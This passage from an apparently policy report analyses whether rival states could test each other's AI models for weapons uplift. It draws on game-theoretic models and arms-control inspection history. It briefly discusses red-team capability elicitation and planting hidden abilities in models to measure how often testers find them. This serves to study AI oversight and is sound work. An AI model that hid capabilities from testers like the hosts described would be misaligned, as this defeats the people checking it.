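An honest host must also consider the risk of a false accusation. Let f be the chance that the testers accuse a clean model, and suppose that an accusation harms an honest host as much as a dishonest one. With the same numbers, the honest host's average gain is 6 − 20f, so it refuses if f is above 0.3. If the testers make an accusation in 40% of the cases where they find nothing, honest hosts will refuse tests that could have cleared them. A panel that replayed each reported result and rejected 95% of the invented ones would cut f to 2%, and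 the honest host would accept again.

The host may also refuse because it doesn't know what its model can do. Developers admit they are unsure what their own models can do, and a government is unlikely to know more than they do. If the host thinks there is a chance q that its model gives uplift, its risk of getting caught is q × d. If d is 0.9, it accepts only if q is below one in three. A host that refuses for this reason hasn't lied in private, but it shouldn't confidently claim in public that its model gives no uplift.

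If the host objects to spying, the rival can make a refusal more informative by proposing a test that exposes less but has nearly as good a chance of finding uplift. With L at 1 instead of 4, honest hosts lose one of their main reasons to refuse, so the rival has good reason to be suspicious of a host that still says no. The offer is worth making only if d stays high, because lowering L to 1 raises the cut-off for keeping liars away from 0.3 to 0.45.

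### Cheap invitations

A host that has only announced an invitation hasn't given anything up yet, and it can still delay the tests by arguing about visas for a year. Quek calls costs that a state will only incur later "installment costs", and notes that they often need another commitment to back them, because the state may stop incurring them.

A host could also let the testers in and throw them out when they get close to a find. If it can always do this in time and faces no penalty for it, K drops out of the calculation and the cut-off doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. Counting an early end to the test as a find would address this, but it would also punish an honest host that had caught the testers stealing, so someone other than the rival would have to judge why the test ended.

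Some invitations are purely for show. A host might offer an afternoon with a chatbot, or set terms it knows the rival will reject and then complain that the rival wasn't interested. Ordinary people don't seem very impressed by gestures that cost little. Quek asked 1,707 American adults about a made-up country that threatens war over a piece of territory. People found a threat that cost the country a little no more credible than one that cost nothing, whether the cost was paid up front, in instalments, or only if the country backed down. They found the threat more credible when the cost was high.

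The exception was a cost that the country would get back if it kept its word. Even a small cost of this kind made the threat more credible. A host could do something similar by lodging a deposit with a third party, to be returned after a null report. This would also address the worry that nobody will enforce K. The rival shouldn't receive a forfeited deposit, because that would give it another reason to invent a find. People judging a fictional threat online are a weak guide to how intelligence agencies would judge a real reassurance.

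The host may also submit a weak model. Its claim about that model may then be true, but its consent is no evidence about stronger models it hasn't declared, and little evidence of how it will act in future. Yoder argues that a rising state's good behaviour is hard to interpret, because even a hostile state has reason to behave well while it is weak. For this reason, Yoder says, American observers couldn't learn much from China's cooperation in the early 2000s. A country that is behind in AI can likewise agree to tests now, when it has little to hide, and refuse them once it has caught up.

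Agreeing to be tested on one subject also isn't necessarily evidence about another. Spence observed that a qualification can be a useful signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a state that lets a rival's virologists test its model may have nothing to hide about biological weapons but a great deal to hide about cyberattacks.

### Promising in advance, and testing each other

A host can deal with several of these objections by promising in advance to accept tests of all its future models above an agreed level. Refusing a test would then break that promise, so refusal would no longer be free of consequences. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes a very mild penalty for one kind of refusal. If a state turns away another country's observer, the inspectors record this in their final report.

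Call the cost of refusing R. An honest host now accepts if B + R > L, and a dishonest one refuses only if:

d > (B − L + R) / (B + K)

If R is 4, an honest host accepts leaks worth up to 14 instead of 10. But the cut-off for the dishonest host rises from 0.3 to 0.5, because it too now loses more by refusing. Before, it would have refused a test with a d of 0.4. Now it accepts, and the testers miss the uplift six times in ten. A binding promise therefore makes refusal more suspicious, but it also makes consent weaker evidence of honesty, so the rival has to rely more on the test itself.

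A host's promise to accept tests can itself signal its intentions if it is made early enough, because a government that plans to build a model for weapons work has more to fear from signing than one that doesn't. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways for institutions to influence states. An early promise to accept tests would to some extent both commit the host and signal its intentions, provided the host couldn't easily leave the agreement later.

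Reciprocity changes the sums in much the same way. If each state may test the other's model only by opening its own, and the chance to test is worth 3 to the host, an honest host will accept leaks worth up to 13, and the cut-off for a dishonest host rises to 0.45. Reciprocity should also discourage made-up findings, since the other side could retaliate with its own.

Two states that test each other can also start with lower stakes. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes a model of Kydd's in which two states decide twice whether to cooperate, the second time for higher stakes. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation, worth 2, to taking advantage of the other side, worth 1. For a hostile state, these values are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if it cooperates and the other doesn't, and both get nothing if neither cooperates. If the first round matters too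 little, hostile states cooperate to win trust and then cheat in the second. If it matters too much, benign states don't dare to cooperate. In between, only benign states cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

With these payoffs, if each state thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 40% and 67% of the second. If the chance is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%. States that trust each other less therefore need a smaller first step, and a narrower range of sizes will work. For AI, a sensible first exchange might involve last year's models, which still matter but no longer hold a developer's most valuable secrets.

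Yoder and Haynes also had people play this game in a laboratory. As Kydd's theory predicts, benign players recognized each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But they cooperated much less often than the theory predicts, and remained quite unsure about each other even after the most credible signals. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, though in theory smaller first stakes should have compensated. Governments that suspect each other of building weapons start with very little trust, so a first exchange of tests would probably reassure them less than the theory predicts.

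## How far do chemical weapons challenge inspections serve as a model?

Every state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention, a 1993 treaty that took effect in 1997, agrees in advance to challenge inspections. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can choose a place and demand that inspectors search it at short notice. State B would like something similar for State A's AI model. But the accuser's own experts cannot take part in the search, and by July 2025 no member had ever requested a challenge inspection.

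### From accusation to report

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets a member request an inspection of any facility or location in another member's territory. Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. Members should first try to settle their doubts by asking the other state questions, which it has ten days to answer, but they can request an inspection without doing so.

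The accuser sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty. The request must describe the suspected breach and include the information behind the suspicion. The accuser can withhold the exact location at first, but the OPCW must tell the accused state where the site is at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.

The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. That takes 31 votes, according to 28 experts from eight countries who worked through an imaginary inspection at a workshop (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). A diplomat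 who misses the meeting, or is still waiting for instructions, in effect votes for the inspection. An agreement on AI testing should copy this rule, because A's allies could easily block a test that needed a majority in favour.

After the inspection team arrives, the accused state can propose a wider site boundary than the one the accuser drew, and the two sides may argue about it at the site for up to 72 hours. The state must let the inspectors inside the original boundary within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. A state that uses all its time at an undeclared site therefore has at least five days to clear away evidence, including the 12 hours' notice. The inspectors can watch the exits while they wait, but they can't search people or private cars. When dozens of vehicles left at a shift change during one practice inspection at a chemical plant, the team concentrated on the lorries.

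The inspection can last no more than 84 hours unless the accused state agrees to an extension. The team must give the OPCW's director-general a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning home and a final report within 30 days of the inspection. The accused state sees a draft and can ask the OPCW to leave out confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons.

The final report of a challenge inspection has to assess how much access the state gave and how far that access allowed the inspectors to do their job. AI testers should have the same duty, because nobody can judge a report that they found no help with weapons without knowing which tools the host refused them and how long they had.

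The Executive Council then considers whether the accused state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser abused that right, the Council can look at making it pay some of the costs.

### The accuser stays outside

The OPCW's director-general picks the inspection team from the organisation's own inspectors, and paragraph 2 of Part X bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from serving on it. This bar limits the analogy more than any other rule, because the case for rival testing depends on testers who badly want to find something, and these inspectors have no stake in the answer.

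The Convention has good reason to use neutral inspectors, who don't work for a government that could exploit a secret find and have nothing to gain from inventing one. They are less motivated to find violations than a rival state's inspectors would be, but more likely to report honestly. The difference in motivation matters little with chemicals, because any competent chemist should get the same reading from the same sample. It could matter a great deal with AI models, where what testers find may depend on how hard they try.

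The accuser can send an observer only if the accused state agrees. That state should normally accept the person proposed, and the final report records any refusal. The observer sees as much of the site as the accused state allows, can talk to his embassy throughout, and can make recommendations, which the inspectors are free to ignore.

An observer may be after secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In a British mock inspection, the man playing the observer had a list of them to collect. His hosts confined him to a small room for the whole inspection, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Tucker concludes that the observer should see enough to confirm that the inspectors did a thorough job. But the observer isn't under the same obligation as the inspectors to protect what he sees.

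An AI version might have one of B's experts sit with a neutral red team and suggest things to try. The search would then draw on B's suspicions without relying on B to report the result. B might still withhold its best methods, since A would probably see any prompt that B's expert suggested.

States can also bypass the OPCW. Article IX, paragraph 2 leaves them free to arrange inspections among themselves by mutual consent. Rivals have inspected each other directly under other treaties, and Sudan says it recently offered direct inspections to the United States.

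The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan had used chemical weapons in its civil war in 2024, which Sudan denies. According to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says U.S. ignored offer to verify chemical weapons allegations* (2026), the Sudanese foreign ministry said in July 2026 that it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground and received no reply. Yet weeks earlier, Sudan's envoy to the United Nations had said that an American team had visited four sites and collected samples. The American government wants the OPCW to inspect. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, quotes its ambassador's demand that Sudan give the organisation's staff "unhindered, transparent access".

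An outsider can't tell from these statements who inspected what, or what they found. A challenge inspection would have produced a report for every member of the treaty. If A and B test each other's models privately, they should at least agree beforehand to keep a written record of what each side asked for and received.

Sudan's invitation is also weak evidence of innocence, because an accused state risks less by inviting a search after much of the evidence has gone. The allegations mostly concern chlorine, which a former British intelligence officer told The National would have dispersed rapidly in Sudan's heat (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026). Inspectors might still find canisters, medical records or witnesses.

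### Why has nobody asked for one?

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested a challenge inspection, or used the related procedure for investigating the alleged use of chemical weapons, since the treaty took effect in 1997.

States have often accused each other of breaking the treaty. By the time of the 2002 workshop, the United States had repeatedly accused Iran, and Cuba had accused the United States. More recently, Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau all sent Sudan requests under Article IX, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The campaign group Human Rights Watch called for a challenge inspection in *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* (2025). Any member of the treaty could have requested one,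 but allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026), published on November 30, mentions no such request. It reports that the Executive Council was still examining the allegations and that former OPCW officials were still calling for an investigation.

Tucker gives several reasons why states are reluctant to request challenge inspections. A request is a political act, it may expose the accuser's intelligence sources, and the accused state may retaliate with a request of its own. The experts at the workshop also worried that, after years without a challenge inspection, people would expect the first one to find a violation.

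A challenge inspection probably wouldn't find chemical weapons. The experts thought a guilty state would almost certainly refuse entry to a building full of chemical shells, because refusing would do it less political damage than getting caught. They expected inspectors to find suspicious traces at most. They advised the accuser to say from the start that finding nothing wouldn't prove the other side innocent. This is correct, but it's hard to get across when the other side is publicly claiming vindication. State B would face the same problem if it demanded a test of State A's model and its own experts found nothing.

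The OPCW's more diplomatic explanation is that states designed the procedure for a different security environment and now ask for special missions instead. The OPCW has carried out such missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and Britain. The British and German governments wanted the inspectors there, which is a much easier situation than the one challenge inspections were meant for.

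Challenge inspections also face practical obstacles. As of May 2025, 51 of the treaty's 193 members hadn't designated an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies the teams could use. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of €83 million, mainly because of unpaid contributions from the United States, which wants the OPCW to inspect Sudan. These problems could delay an inspection, but they hardly explain why no member has requested one in 28 years.

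The right to demand an inspection may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, though nobody knows how to measure this. Still, the record suggests that an AI agreement shouldn't make every test depend on an accusation. The OPCW also inspects declared chemical plants routinely, with no accusation needed. If A and B agreed to test each other's models at every major release, B wouldn't have to start a diplomatic quarrel each time it wanted to test A's.

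### Managed access

A state under inspection usually has secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. The Convention's managed access rules let the state shield these secrets while still showing that it complies. The state must give as much access as it can, and it may not use secrecy to hide a violation.

John Walker, a British arms control official, told the 2002 workshop what his government had learned from trial inspections of its own sites. One lesson was that inspectors can have some form of access to any building, however sensitive. Another was that inspectors became suspicious when staff were very eager to help, because the inspectors felt they were being led.

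Most of the measures in paragraphs 46 to 50 of Part X have some counterpart in an AI test.

| Managed access measure | Counterpart in an AI test | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Remove papers and cover equipment | Hide the weights and training methods, and let testers use the model through an interface | Small if they can still have the safeguards removed and the model trained further; large if they can't |
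| Log off computers | None for the model, which has to run; the host can disconnect its other systems | Little or none |
| Analyse samples only for listed chemicals | Test only agreed subjects, or show testers only a pass or a fail | Testers miss dangerous help outside the list |
| Let inspectors pick some rooms at random | Let testers pick some subjects or servers at random | Good for checking that servers run the same model; poor for finding a single dangerous skill |
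| Let only one inspector into an area | Let only one tester see sensitive material | The result depends on one person's skill |
| Offer other proof about areas that stay closed | Show training records, or run a test while the testers watch | Can support the claim but can't establish it |

The limit on sample analysis has caused trouble even in chemistry. The OPCW uses "blinding" software that hides part of the result to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, it reports only whether the sample contains a chemical from Schedule 1, one of the treaty's three lists. The chemist can't tell whether the match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly. The software also doesn't report chemicals outside those lists, so a state that had invented a new poison would pass.

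A pass-or-fail display would hurt a red team even more, because testers learn from failures. If a model gives nine correct steps and then makes a mistake, a good tester can see what to try next from the full answer, but not from a display that shows only "fail". For chemical analysis, the workshop's alternative was to show the inspectors the whole result and let the accused state's representatives watch them work. That could suit AI tests too, if the rival is willing to let the host see its methods.

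Random selection works well only for some kinds of search. In the workshop's imaginary inspection, the accused state let the team examine 5 of the 15 rooms in a research laboratory, chosen at random. If one room held a weapons project, the inspectors had a one-in-three chance of choosing it. If three rooms did, the inspectors' chance of choosing at least one was 74%. Some of the experts thought a laboratory was the wrong place to use random selection, which works best for rows of similar buildings such as storage bunkers.

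The subjects a model knows about are more like laboratory rooms than bunkers. A model may give no useful help with fourteen poisons but dangerous help with a fifteenth. Several of the experts would have let the inspectors walk through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms to search thoroughly. A red team could similarly run short tests on every subject, then spend most of its time on those where the model did suspiciously well.

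The duty to offer other proof is the hardest to apply to AI models. Staff at a chemical plant can lift the corner of a cover to show part of what is underneath, or let an inspector look from the doorway to see that a room contains only filing cabinets, and this may be enough. The host of an AI test can't offer a similar glimpse of what a model is able to do. It can show that it removed virology papers from the training data, which makes dangerous knowledge of viruses less likely, but the model may have learned the same facts from other sources.

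### A chemical and a capability

An inspector tests a sample to find out whether it contains a listed chemical. The result doesn't depend on how badly she wants to find it, and a second competent laboratory should get the same result from the same sample. A red team tests whether anyone could get dangerous help from a model, and two teams can honestly disagree about the same model because one thought of something that the other didn't.

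The OPCW's way of vetting laboratories could narrow this gap. It sends samples to outside laboratories and updates its list of approved ones after each round of proficiency tests. Red teams could take a similar test. A neutral body would train a model to have a harmless but well-hidden ability, give the model to several teams, and count how many found the ability. If nine in ten did, that would be some evidence for a detection probability of about 90%, a figure that A and B would otherwise have to guess. A real weapons ability might be harder to find than a planted one, so the test would give only a rough estimate.

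The contrast between chemicals and capabilities isn't always this sharp. Chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical, widely used to treat water, so finding some in Sudan proves very little. Investigators have to work out what people meant to do with it, so besides taking samples, challenge inspectors would interview staff and search production records, purchase orders and overtime sheets for anything that didn't fit the official story.

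AI testers should do the same, for example by asking the developer's staff what worried them about the model and comparing the answers with the company's own test results. If an engineer had seen the model design a working attack, the testers might learn more from an hour with her notes than from a month of prompting the model. This evidence depends much less on how well testers can draw out the model's abilities. The testers would need computing skills that the OPCW lacked in 2002, when it didn't recruit experts in examining computers for evidence.

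The Convention's 84-hour limit would be too short for testing an AI model. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that B's experts have a 50% chance of finding uplift in a month if it is there. At the same rate, they would have about an 8% chance in 84 hours, and a report that they found nothing would lower a 30% suspicion of uplift only to 28%. A single run of the median length for GPT-6 Astra in the Zero Energy test would take up about half the visit.

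AI testers can partly make up for a short visit by running many copies of a model at once, whereas the OPCW's staff estimated that a team of chemical inspectors could collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site. But extra copies don't help much if nobody has had time to think of the right approach. Under Part X, inspectors are also supposed to start with the least intrusive methods wherever possible. A red team that followed this rule might spend most of its 84 hours typing questions and never train the model further.

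Rival testing, as described so far, is also much narrower than a challenge inspection. It covers only the declared model, whereas the Convention lets an accuser send inspectors to a plant the other state has not declared. The treaty's negotiators wanted this as a safety net, since a state that cheats is unlikely to do so at a declared site. An AI agreement could give B the same right to demand a test of an undeclared model, but B would first have to learn that the model existed. In the workshop's story, infrared pictures showed unusual night-time work at the suspect plant, but data centres normally run all night, and a picture of the roof can't show which models are on the servers.

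## What happened when rival states inspected each other directly?

When two states sign an arms control treaty, they nearly always do the inspecting themselves. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) draws on a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament institute at Uppsala University in Sweden. Of the 61 verification mechanisms in treaties between two states, 58 rely on the parties' own staff, an arrangement known as party-on-party inspection. In treaties with more than two members, the share is 53%, and international bodies do the rest.

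The count covers 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements, where a mechanism is a way of checking compliance that a treaty provides for. It doesn't include the inspections that followed, so a procedure that inspectors used hundreds of times counts the same as one that nobody used. The figures therefore show which mechanisms rivals were willing to sign but not how well they worked.

International bodies handle 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, which deals with accusations, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Thirteen is a small number, but the preference makes sense because an accuser's own report on the accused is unlikely to convince anyone else. If State B tested State A's model, it would be a party-on-party inspector trying to prove an accusation.

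Researchers using the same data disagree about what it means for AI. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories and build an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, think bilateral exchanges won't be enough and want a new inspectorate for AI. The history of particular inspections is more helpful here than counting treaty clauses, which can't settle the disagreement.

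### Three visits or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about direct inspections for decades before they carried any out. In early 1963, they disagreed over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven visits a year. The visits were needed because seismometers couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley points out, inspectors could also spy. Each extra visit would have reassured the United States further while giving the Soviet Union more reason to fear spying.

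The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a number of inspections. The test ban treaty they signed later in 1963 covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which needed inspectors to verify. Governments negotiating over AI could easily do the same, by agreeing on whatever they can check from outside and leaving out the models themselves.

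Opponents of a test ban also used technical doubts to argue against it. A state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a big enough underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, says that opponents made the assumptions most favorable to a cheating state, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to muffle a test this way. An opponent of AI testing would find it even easier to raise doubts, because anyone can imagine a prompt that the testers didn't try.

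The Soviet position changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. From January 1987, the 35-nation Stockholm Document let a state send four officers to inspect another's large military exercises, and the host could not refuse. States used this right five times in the first year, whereas they have not used the chemical weapons treaty's challenge inspections. However, asking to inspect a military exercise carries much less political risk than accusing another government of making poison gas.

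### Watching the factory gate

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required their countries to destroy about 2,700 ground-launched missiles. Joseph Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the official American history, reports that each side could inspect the other's missile bases and depots, and that the two governments carried out more than 150 such inspections in the first eight weeks. Each could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one missile plant in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years.

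The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile and was still making other motors. Between 400 and 500 vehicles passed through the plant's gates each week. The inspectors watched them all leave, but they could examine only those with cargo at least as big as the Pershing's first stage, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. They checked the size with a tape measure and a fixed rod. They could also walk round the two-mile fence. The inspectors could therefore confirm, without learning how Hercules made its motors, that no Pershing stage was leaving by the gate.

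The Americans had a harder job at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometres inside the Soviet Union. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile, and the inspectors had to distinguish it from the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. They couldn't do that with a tape measure alone, so the treaty let them install CargoScan, which used radiation to image the inside of a container. Harahan calls its installation and early operation controversial.

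Both governments assumed that some inspectors would try to spy. The FBI chose the deputy director for counterintelligence at the American inspection agency, and Hercules gave all its employees security training. General Roland Lajoie, who headed the inspection agency, said escorts would accompany the Soviet inspectors everywhere "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". Soviet officials at Votkinsk kept asking how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to find out.

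Colonel Connell, one of the two commanders at Votkinsk, told a reporter that he was "paid to be skeptical". But his inspectors and their hosts produced a common record by entering measurements on forms that both sides had approved, and each side kept an original of every report. A joint commission in Geneva handled disagreements, and in December 1989 the two governments changed the length limit at Magna to 3.25 metres.

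The two governments trusted the results enough to sign START in 1991, a bigger treaty on long-range missiles with its own inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, START or its successor, though this can't rule out failures that nobody discovered. Baker also notes that the inspections mostly involved simple measurement. The inspectors had additional information from satellites and spies, whereas a team of hackers testing a model would have no equivalent of a satellite photograph to show them where to look.

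### Measuring each other's bombs

In 1988 the same two governments let each other measure a nuclear explosion. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two governments also disagreed about how to measure a test's size. Soviet scientists preferred to use seismic waves recorded far away. The Americans wanted to put a cable in a hole near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, which required people and equipment at the other side's test site.

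They tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists took their instruments to Nevada for an American test on August 17, and American scientists took theirs to Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan for a Soviet test on September 14. The experiment let each side see how the other's equipment worked and what it would be like to have foreigners on the site. It couldn't show whether the Soviet Union had cheated in the past, and wasn't meant to. In 1990 the two governments signed new rules that allowed both kinds of measurement, and the treaty finally took effect that December.

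This is a good precedent for AI. States A and B could first test their methods on two old models whose abilities they already know, when no accusation depends on the result. But they would have more to disagree about than the physicists did, because the physicists only had to estimate an explosion's yield.

### Looking for germ weapons

The United States ended its biological weapons programme in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, as Milton Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union then joined the 1972 treaty, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections, and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

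Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and his co-author Raymond Zilinskas believe false stories spread by American operatives helped convince Soviet leaders that the American programme had continued in secret, and may have led them to expand their work on anthrax.

In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, defected to Britain and described the weapons programme. Under pressure from London and Washington, Gorbachev agreed to let experts visit. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in all the visits, wrote about them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). Ken Alibek described them in his memoir, *Biohazard*. He was deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian agency that did much of the Soviet weapons work. He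 deceived the first visitors, joined the Soviet team that went to America, and then defected there.

| When | Visitors | Places | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Americans and British | Four Biopreparat institutes | Explosive test chambers, huge fermenters, smallpox research that nobody could explain |
| December 1991 | Soviets, with British observers | Fort Detrick, Dugway, Pine Bluff and a vaccine maker in Pennsylvania | Remains of the programme that ended in 1969 |
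| October 1993 and January 1994 | Americans and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk, and Obolensk for a second time | Hardened production buildings, aerosol test chambers, space for weapons-filling lines |
| February and March 1994 | Russians | Two Pfizer sites and an animal disease laboratory in the US; Evans Medical in Liverpool | A derelict anthrax plant from the 1940s; a British firm that had packaged anthrax vaccine |

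#### How the hosts hid a weapons programme

The Soviet side had months to prepare for the first visit while diplomats argued over its terms. Alibek describes a plan to waste the visitors' time. The bus driver went slowly, the institute directors gave long speeches and held long lunches, and the hosts served plenty of vodka and cognac. At Obolensk, the hosts warned the visitors that they might have to spend two weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. But Alibek had ordered a complete disinfection that weekend, and says the visitors could have walked through without protective clothing.

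Some of the visitors' best evidence came from things the hosts had forgotten or explained badly. Chris Davis, who led the British group, shone a torch into a dark room after a scuffle with his guide and saw walls pitted by explosions. The guide said workmen's hammers had made the marks. In Leningrad the visitors found a powerful milling machine, too heavy to move, and an official told them it was for grinding salt. At the virus institute near Novosibirsk, according to Kelly, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but their superiors then denied it.

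Davis told Alibek over dinner that the team didn't believe a word. But the visitors had no right to take samples, and Alibek kept them on the ground floor of the virus institute, below the laboratories for smallpox and Ebola. Biopreparat reported afterwards that the foreigners were suspicious but could prove nothing. Kelly similarly thinks the visits confirmed what Western intelligence already believed, without producing a "smoking gun".

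#### What the Soviet team reported about America

Thirteen Soviet visitors flew to Washington in December 1991. Military intelligence had shown them satellite photographs of suspicious buildings, including a round one at Fort Detrick in Maryland that looked like a test chamber. Alibek heard from a colleague that Yuri Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, had told them before they left to "come back with evidence that the Americans are making weapons".

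The inspectors searched hard. The round building at Fort Detrick held a pile of grey powder, which a colonel tasted and found to be road salt. Another officer climbed on a laboratory bench and pulled tiles out of the ceiling. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas, a third stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to check that it really was a water tower.

Alibek remembers rusty doors at Dugway in Utah and a notebook from 1973 lying in the dust at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, where scientists were now researching tissue transplants. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, against some two thousand in the Soviet Union. By the time the team reached Arkansas, he was convinced that the American programme was over, and the head of the Soviet virus institute agreed. The military members of the team did not. One, who had called the trip "eyewash", took the lack of evidence as a sign of how well the Americans were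 hiding things.

Alibek says the team wrote a ten-page report, and Kalinin and a colleague attached a "summary" stating that the team's observations proved the American weapons programme still existed. The report went to the Kremlin with a recommendation from the military that Russia continue its own offensive research. In Alibek's view, Kalinin needed an American threat to preserve his agency.

Kelly remembers the Soviet conclusion differently. He says the team claimed that the United States had a "mothballed" capability that it could bring back into use. This claim was at least connected to what the visitors had seen, which included old fermenters, dilapidated weapons bunkers, and outdoor test grids that still worked. Kelly thinks the claim was an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about the Soviet programme. Moscow may have made the milder claim to foreigners and the stronger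 one at home, but neither man says so.

Alibek is the only source for the story of the summary, and he wrote as a defector whose account reflects well on him. His description of the sites is better supported, because Kelly also describes them as run-down. In either version, a hostile team searched an innocent host, found no active programme, and told its government there was cause for concern. The earlier calculations treated a false accusation as a move by State B against State A, but if Alibek is right, Kalinin deceived his own leaders first.

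#### Why the visits stopped

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and Kelly partly credits the early visits for this admission. That September, the three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement, which opened non-military biological sites in all three countries to visits at any time. The agreement had broken down within four years.

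Russia first investigated Pasechnik's old institute, with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry found nothing wrong. When the visits resumed, the hosts defined each site by its legal owner rather than by its fence, so the visitors could see a suspicious building next door only if they gave up one of their four permitted sites. No Western team ever got into the military laboratories, which Kelly considers the main part of the programme, with Biopreparat only peripheral.

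The return visits caused a different problem by angering the American drug industry. Gorbachev's first invitation had asked for nothing in exchange, but Soviet officials soon demanded to see Western sites as well, and in 1994 the Russians chose two belonging to the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company. Even so, the industry's anger contributed to the US government's decision in 2001 to reject an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty. If a government volunteered an AI company's best model for testing by a rival state, the company would presumably be at least as angry.

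Evans Medical in Liverpool handled its inspection better. With help from a team of government advisers, it gave the Russians the access they asked for and showed that it had never made anthrax.

The last dispute was about past weapons programmes. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave Russia a confidential account of theirs. Russia gave nothing in return until October, and Kelly says it then gave far less than they had expected. Negotiators also failed to agree on access to military sites and to sites in other countries. In April 1996 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state, who never answered.

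### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission to find and destroy Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The commission was an international body, so this wasn't direct inspection of one state by another. But governments lent it most of its inspectors, and many came from the United States and Britain, which had just fought Iraq and would later bomb it again.

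The inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers than the visitors to Russia, but Iraq still denied for years that it had had a biological weapons programme. Kelly, who also took part in many of these inspections, says that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, admitted to part of its programme only after an important defector had given a credible account of it.

Iraq complained throughout that the inspectors were spies, and some of them were. In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to listen to Iraqi communications. American officials then told reporters that spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams to find hidden weapons. In March the Post reported that the United States had also built listening equipment into the network that carried pictures from the commission's remote cameras, without telling the commission.

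Much of this comes from unnamed officials, but two senior figures in the commission have supported parts of it. Scott Ritter, one of the commission's leading inspectors, was a former marine who had been in the first American team at Votkinsk. He said the United States had taken over a listening operation meant to find hidden weapons and used it for its own purposes. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who ran the commission until 1997, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States had wanted information on Saddam Hussein's movements.

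By then the commission no longer existed. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and the Security Council replaced it a year later. The scandal shows that running inspections through a neutral body does little to protect the host if a rival supplies the staff and equipment. The spying doesn't prove that Iraq had been honest, since a government can hide weapons from inspectors who are spying on it.

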